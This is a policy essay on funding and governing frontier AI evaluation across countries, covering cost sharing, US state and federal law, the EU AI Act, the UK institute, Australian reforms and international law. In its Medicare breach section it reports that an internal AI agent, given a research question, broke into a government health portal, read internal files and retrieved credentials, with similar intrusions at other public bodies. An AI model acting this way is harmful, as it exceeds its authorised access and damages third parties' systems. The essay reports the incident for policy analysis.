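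### Secret results and disputed exposure

Secrecy limits some benefits of evaluation more than others. If a test leads the developer to fix a model, people abroad are safer even if they never see the report. But when a test only warns defenders about a weakness in their own systems, most of the benefit stays in one country if its government keeps the warning secret. Other countries then have to repeat the work because they can't rely on the best evaluation done elsewhere.

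Rival countries may still be able to share methods. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), common evaluation methods would let countries build on one another's results, and testing models in many languages requires expertise from many places. Developing tests of sensitive abilities together could help a rival catch up, but building ordinary benchmarks together seems to carry little risk. The United States and China could agree on how to measure whether a sandbox contains a model without exchanging findings about weapons-related risks.

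Disputes over exposure are harder to avoid, since each country pays less if it appears less exposed. Suppose the seven countries split the cost of additional units according to the exposure they report, and one small country reports 5% instead of its true 10%. The group still buys almost as much evaluation, but that country's payment falls from $6 million to about $3 million. If all seven report half their true exposure, the reported benefit of each unit also halves, and they buy six units instead of eight.

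An outside body could estimate a country's exposure to cyberattacks from public facts, such as how many hospitals run a particular software package. That would make it harder for countries to lie about their exposure. For an engineered pandemic, nobody has good figures to check a country's claim against.

### Dividing the bill between countries

The countries do not need to agree on one exact way to split the cost of the three additional units. The large country gains from the deal if it pays less than $42 million, and each small country gains if it pays less than $10.5 million. The table compares several rules for splitting the cost, in millions of dollars. It assumes that the large country hosts all the developers, and the gains exclude any sales those developers lose.

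| Rule for sharing the $60 million | Large country pays | Large country's gain | Each small country pays | Each small country's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 24 | 18 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Equal payments | 8.6 | 33.4 | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| Income, if the large country has 60% of it | 36 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Income, if the large country has 80% of it | 48 | −6 | 2 | 8.5 |
| The host pays everything | 60 | −18 | 0 | 10.5 |

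Income is a practical basis for sharing costs because statistics offices already measure it and a country cannot easily hide most of its economy. Countries that could not afford to pay in proportion to their exposure would also pay less. But when income is much more concentrated than exposure, the richest country loses from the deal and has no selfish reason to sign.

Charging the host country for everything comes closest to the polluter-pays principle, but the host is least likely to accept this option because it would pay the full cost. Its taxpayers would not have to bear that cost, however, since the government could collect the $60 million from its developers, who create the risk. How countries divide the cost is a separate decision from how each country raises its share. A treaty could set the shares and require governments to recover their contributions from any developers they host.

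Setting contributions by formula does not guarantee that countries will pay them either. Olson and Zeckhauser compared what 97 members of the United Nations paid in 1961 with their assessed contributions. Larger economies tended to pay a larger share of what they owed, in some cases more than the full amount, with a rank correlation of 0.40. An evaluation fund that depends on small countries paying every year will therefore probably fall short. Collecting the money from developers before governments can spend it on something else could avoid this.

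### Payments to other countries

Side payments suit weakest-link tasks because a small sum to one reluctant country can protect many others. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes funds, modelled on the Global Environment Facility, to pay for AI research, infrastructure and public data for poorer countries through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Money for infrastructure could also allow more places to host a dangerous training run, so donors worried about containment should also pay for inspectors and secure test facilities.

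In one model that Agrawal and colleagues cite, neighbouring communities make such payments voluntarily and reach an efficient result even with spillovers, because residents can move and each community wants to prevent unwanted migration. Few people would emigrate because a foreign laboratory had weak sandboxes, so governments have much less reason to pay voluntarily. Payments to a lax host also carry the danger described earlier, that the recipient keeps or creates a risk in order to be paid for reducing it. Paying only for documented enforcement costs would limit that danger, but a host that stood to lose large profits would probably refuse.

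### Market access and clubs

A country with a large market can require foreign developers to test their models at their own expense. Suppose a developer would earn $50 million in the large country, which admits only models that have passed a $20 million test. The developer would pay for the test wherever it is based, and if it sells the same model everywhere, any resulting repair would protect all seven countries. A small country where the developer would earn $5 million cannot impose the test alone, because the developer would leave. Five such countries acting together could impose it, because the developer would earn $25 million across them, more than the test costs.

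The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the standard precedent. In Barrett's account, it succeeded because members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made free-riding costly and reassured members that others would comply. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set limits for only 38 wealthy countries and gave the others a reason to leave the work to them. Anomaly considers this explanation incomplete, because ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. On that reasoning, trade conditions should work better for evaluation than for long delays or bans, because evaluation costs little compared with a frontier model's revenue.

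An effective agreement may need only a few countries. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes that countries recognise one another's assessments, so that developers need not repeat them, and use export controls to discourage free-riding. It argues that basic agreement among the United States, the European Union and a third major jurisdiction would do much to stop companies from seeking out jurisdictions with weak rules. However, American policy has changed quickly between administrations, as the paper notes, and an agreement that depends on three members could fail if one leaves.

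A ProMarket summary of work by Lancieri and colleagues describes a "benign fragmentation" in which each country regulates according to its own values and companies can afford to comply with all the rules. That is reasonable for consumer protection, where a country's rules mainly affect its own residents. It offers little help when a model trained under one country's rules can attack servers in another.

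A club can also attract members by reserving some benefits for those that pay. Early warnings of software flaws are a poor choice, because attackers could reach members through outsiders' unrepaired computers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a better division for a proposed international safety project, which would publish what it learned about safety and let members own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. Non-payers would still receive the safety findings, but access to the inventions would give them a reason to pay.

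Clubs and conditions on market access have the least effect on work that a government wants to hide. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that countries may sign safety agreements and secretly continue development through classified programmes or private companies. A classified model earns nothing from foreign customers, so its developer loses no revenue when other countries close their markets to it. To find the model, other club members would need their own intelligence or the right to inspect the country's laboratories.

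## State, national and international authority over evaluation

A government can compel a developer to accept an evaluation if it has power over the company, its staff or its sales. California has all three kinds of power over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which have their headquarters there. This gives the state more control over frontier evaluation than most national governments have.

### Rules made in California

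California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while public bodies check the companies' claims.

Developers usually train one model for all their markets, so a safeguard they add to comply with California's law also protects people in other states and countries. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks, and Ziosi expects governments abroad to face many of the same questions.

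People in Ohio and Lyon have no vote in California, but they pay part of the bill when developers pass compliance costs on to customers. This helps explain why California acts even though it has only about a ninth of the American population. Under the hypothetical figures used earlier, a jurisdiction with so small a share of the benefit would not fund any evaluation itself, but California can require companies to pay for it.

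California may still require too little evaluation, because it gains from hosting the developers. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits. Under SB 53, incident reports go to Californian officials, who have no duty to warn a foreign government. An intrusion that injures nobody may not count as a reportable incident.

### Federal override

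Congress can replace state AI laws with a national one, which lawyers call federal preemption. Under Oates's guideline, a service belongs with the lowest level of government that covers its benefits and costs. For risks such as cyberattacks, this favours Congress over any single state. Some defenders of state power agree. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states keep authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online.

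Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told the same panel that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses. That is a reasonable complaint about AI law in general but a weak one about frontier evaluation, because the main House bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and very few small businesses do.

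CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind. Audits of a few large developers would probably slow adoption very little, so the figure has almost no bearing on whether states should be able to require them.

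The best reason to oppose overriding state laws is that Congress requires no frontier evaluation of its own. If Congress barred states from requiring audits without replacing them, the audits in Illinois would end and only developers' voluntary commitments would remain. Fiefia also objected to the three-year freeze on state laws in a bipartisan House draft, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft in June.

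The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without a new statute. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to do this. Colorado replaced its law before any court had ruled.

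Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. Fiefia's frontier AI bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February the White House told the Republican leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in that chamber (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

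### After the midterm elections

After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January, its starting point on overriding state law will be the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

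On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave more protective ones in force. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues also report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

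A federal floor would resemble von Hagen's compromise, in which a national government sets minimum tests and a more exposed state can add to them. But someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a federal law required an audit every two years by an auditor an agency assigned, while a state law required one every year by an auditor the developer chose. The state law would require more audits, but the evidence from Gujarat suggests that the federal auditors would report more honestly. A developer could challenge the state law in court and delay the yearly audit while judges decided.

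As of early December 2026, neither a federal floor nor a bill preempting state laws without one can easily become law. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a floor would need at least four Republican votes. If President Trump vetoed it, Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. His administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which a floor beneath stricter state laws would not provide. A bill preempting state laws without a floor would have to pass a House with a large Democratic majority. State laws will therefore probably remain in force for some time, and more may follow, since the Democrats won full control of six more state governments.

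### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, which gives it stronger powers over evaluation than any American agency has.

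Under Article 92 of the act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model itself when the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer has complied, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, far more than a test would cost.

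A scientific panel advises the office. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June, as Stan reports. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert", which may lead to an evaluation, though the panel can't order one itself. An alert lets people outside the Commission formally record a risk even if officials would prefer to avoid a dispute with an American company or its government.

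Developers pay for their own tests and paperwork. The EU budget, and so ultimately Europe's taxpayers, covers the Commission's evaluations. Very large online platforms, by contrast, pay the EU a yearly fee for their own supervision. The law caps that fee at 0.05% of a platform's worldwide net income, so a platform that reports no profit owes nothing. If the EU charged frontier developers a similar fee, it would do better to base it on revenue, since some of them make large losses.

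The Commission answers to the European Parliament, which can dismiss it with a two-thirds majority, so voters in 27 countries have some indirect control over the tests. The EU's courts can also cancel or reduce the Commission's fines. Americans benefit from any fix the Commission forces a developer to make but have no say in it, just as Europeans have no say in California's decisions.

The act is weakest before a model goes on the market, which is the stage at which the July breach began. It generally excludes research, testing and development at that stage, and it doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. A prototype that a developer never meant to sell would probably fall outside most of the act's rules, even if its agents hacked a European hospital.

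### The United Kingdom

British taxpayers fund an institute that mostly tests models from American-owned companies. In return, the British government learns what new models can do before most other governments do, and it can prepare its defences. The institute also finds flaws that developers then fix, which benefits people in other countries too. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

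Much of the benefit of Britain's tests goes to people in other countries, but when the stakes are high enough, the benefit to Britain alone can still justify the cost. The developer pays nothing for the testing.

The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory right to test an unreleased model. It cannot require a developer to allow more time before a release, hand over training records or act on a test result. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but Parliament has not passed them. Ministers answer to Parliament for the institute's work, so if a developer withdrew its cooperation, voters could vote out the ministers but would have no such power over the developer.

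Developers have reasons to cooperate with the institute. Its specialists can draw on the security services' knowledge of real attackers, which private evaluators lack, and a developer benefits if someone competent finds a flaw before criminals do. Developers have less reason to cooperate when a test might delay a profitable release. A law could require them to give the institute access to their models as a condition of selling in Britain, and charge them for the tests. This would move the cost to those who create the risk, but the institute would lose some of the goodwill it now depends on.

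### The Medicare breach

Australia has no frontier developer, but in June 2026 it had a breach similar to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was using research questions to train and test an internal model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics.

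Documents that the government later gave to parliament show what happened next, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics body. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Without an account or a password, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It listed and read internal files and wrote a small file of its own. OpenAI says it found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

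OpenAI identified the intrusion only in August, while reviewing billions of past runs because of the Hugging Face breach. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, by emailing an address the public can use to report security flaws. That was 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it.

A country that wants prompt warnings needs someone to receive them, and the Australian side was slow too. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only nine days after the email.

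OpenAI's account also changed. In its email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys used to get into a system. According to IT-Online, OpenAI's public statement of 28 September said the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. A longer review may have turned up more, but for 18 days Services Australia had a reassuring description from the only party with a full record of what the agent had done.

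The statement, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), apologises for the access and the company's response. It also covers three other public bodies. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system. In New South Wales, the model obtained settings and logs from a crime-mapping tool, but no individual's crime records. OpenAI believes the agents downloaded only public material from the national health statistics body.

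A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports this answer and adds that OpenAI now monitors training in real time. The week before the hearing, the company had told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

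Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. Neither company was required to look. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both said they would welcome a duty to report and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify.

### What a country without a developer can do

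On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one recommendation, which is only to "consider" compulsory reporting of incidents and misaligned behaviour. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further and said companies would have to report. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

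Australia's bill would create an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute, which is part of a government department, would carry out the checks. Unless the law charges developers a fee, Australian taxpayers would pay to test models that might harm them. Such a fee would have a precedent, since Australia already charges banks and other financial companies for the cost of regulating them.

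Australia's power over OpenAI comes mainly from its market, where OpenAI has customers and revenue that a court could reach. The internal model was never for sale, so a rule that applied only to products on the Australian market would not have covered it. The government could instead require any developer that sells anything in Australia to report intrusions into Australian systems by any of its models, wherever they are running. CNA reports that the regulator would oversee security during development as well as deployment, which suggests that the government has a similar rule in mind.

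Obeying a reporting rule would cost a developer little, and far less than leaving Australia, a rich country of about 28 million people. The Australian government would find it harder to impose a long delay before each release. It also wants American AI companies to invest in the country, which gives it a reason to be lenient even without a developer of its own.

The review suggested extending criminal law with a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm after the company failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. Australia adopted a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024. An AI offence would apply whether or not anybody intended the agent to break in, and it would give developers a reason to buy thorough evaluations as evidence that they took care. Several Australian experts wanted the government to prosecute OpenAI over the June breach. Albanese did not answer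 directly when a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

The plans have two gaps. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test such models. The public also cannot judge the reasons for the plans, because the government released the recommendations without the findings. Albanese suggested that the findings were withheld for national security. Services Australia, whose portal failed, helped to run the review, which is some reason to want someone independent to read the findings.

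### International law on harm that crosses borders

Australia could in theory complain to the United States instead of to OpenAI. The main precedent is the Trail Smelter case. From the 1920s a private smelter in Trail, British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted into Washington State and damaged farms and forests. Canada agreed by treaty to pay $350,000 for the damage up to 1932 and to let a tribunal decide the rest. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It also ordered the smelter to limit its emissions and run measuring instruments.

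The tribunal also had to decide who should pay for investigating the fumes. It refused to make Canada repay what the American government had already spent. For later years, the United States could recover up to $7,500 a year for investigators, but only if the two governments agreed that the smelter had done damage that year. The United States therefore had to pay for any investigation that found no damage. Applied to AI, that rule would discourage the people at risk from looking for dangers before they caused harm, when evaluation is most useful.

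The case also depended on Canada's consent. The United States has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice since the 1980s, so Australia could not sue it there over an AI agent without US consent or a treaty that allowed the claim.

In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted draft articles on preventing harm across borders. They cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm to another state, including a low probability of disastrous harm. The state where the activity takes place should require prior authorisation, base its decision on a risk assessment, and send the available information to the states likely to be affected. The states should consult one another and weigh, among other factors, how much each is prepared to contribute to the cost of prevention. If they fail to agree, the first state may still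 authorise the activity, provided it takes the others' interests into account.

This gives the people at risk a say but not a veto, and it makes the host country responsible for arranging evaluation. But governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, and the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". Smoke and river water clearly qualify. Stolen files do not fit well, although a water pump wrecked by an agent might. Notification is also difficult. Canada could tell from the wind where smoke would go, but nobody could have predicted that a question about skin medicines would lead an agent to Medicare.

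States may already have some legal duty to assess cross-border harms. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that general international law may now require an environmental assessment when an industrial project could cause significant harm across a border. The court left each state to decide what the assessment must contain. Even if courts extended that duty to AI, a host country could satisfy it with a fairly weak test.

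The commission's 2006 principles, which are also non-binding, deal with losses that occur despite prevention. Under them, each state should ensure that victims, including those abroad, get prompt and adequate compensation. The operator of the activity should be liable without proof of fault and should carry insurance or other financial security. Where appropriate, the industry should set up a common fund, and if these measures fall short, the state should find more money. This is close to Weil's plan but adds foreign victims, whom insurers now have little reason to count.

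A claim against the United States would also have to connect the country to the breach. Under the commission's separate articles on state responsibility, a state is generally not responsible for a private company's actions unless the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Nobody has suggested that the American government directed OpenAI's research questions. Australia would have to argue that the United States failed to take reasonable care to stop companies on its territory from harming others. That is hard to show because this was the first breach of its kind and the damage was small. It becomes easier with each further incident, because inaction is harder to excuse when a government knows of the danger.

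### The network of AI institutes and the IAEA

Governments that test models have also begun to work together. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Australia, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. They compare methods and have run joint tests, some in several languages. China is not a member. People who want something stronger often suggest a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons.

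| | Network of AI institutes | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Each member funds its own institute | Members pay assessed shares, based mainly on national income |
| Access | Whatever developers or national laws allow each institute | Inspections under binding agreements with states |
| Votes | The network makes no decisions that bind members | One vote per member in the general conference, with most powers in a 35-seat board |

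Assessed contributions, which member states are required to pay, would give an AI agency a steadier income than donations and keep it from depending on developers for money. The IAEA's statute suspends the vote of a member that falls two years behind on its contributions. If an AI agency cost $100 million a year and divided the bill roughly as the IAEA does, the United States would pay about $25 million and the poorest members perhaps $1,000 each.

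If an international evaluation body gave each member one vote, countries that paid almost nothing could outvote those that paid nearly everything. That would suit those who think exposure to harm should count for more than payment, but the countries that host developers would be unlikely to join. The IAEA's founders dealt with the same problem by reserving board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI board modelled on this would favour the United States and China, which have the least reason to want strict tests of their own developers.

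The comparison also overstates the IAEA's authority. Its compulsory inspections check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. Power stations can harm neighbours much as a frontier model can, but the agency's experts review a plant's safety only when the country invites them. Inspectors can detect missing nuclear fuel by counting and weighing what remains, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The agency also depends on states' continuing consent, which North Korea withdrew in 2002 when it expelled the inspectors.

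The 1986 treaty on early notification, which governments concluded within months of Chernobyl, is a better nuclear precedent for the near future. It requires a state to promptly notify others of an accident whose radiation could affect them. An AI version would require the host country to pass on a developer's report within days. It would not need inspectors, votes or a large budget, and it would have given Australia most of what it lacked in August.

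After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI. The dialogue could help them agree on test methods, but it gives neither government a right to evaluate the other country's models.

### Countries without market power

A poor country with few paying customers has less bargaining power than Australia, because a developer would rather leave that country's market than pay for a test there.

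Such a country can still rely on evaluations done elsewhere. It could admit only models that comply with the EU's rules, which would cost developers almost nothing if they already sold in Europe. But a test designed for Europe may miss attacks on the older software that many poor countries use, or dangerous answers in languages that the testers don't speak. Countries could jointly require those tests as a condition of selling in any of their markets, as members of the African Union might, though each would be tempted to make a separate deal.

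Countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh have votes at the United Nations. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence on AI, and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel reviews existing research and cannot demand access to a model. The institutions that have such access are in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and they are not accountable to Kenyan or Bangladeshi voters.

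The governments with power over developers could narrow that gap with little effort. The EU's AI Act lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. The EU could give foreign governments the same right, and guarantee them a reply by a fixed date and a warning whenever an evaluation finds a flaw that exposes their systems. California could do the same with its incident reports. A health ministry in Nairobi would still have no vote on a model's release, but it would not have to wait for a company to tell it that an agent had accessed its servers.
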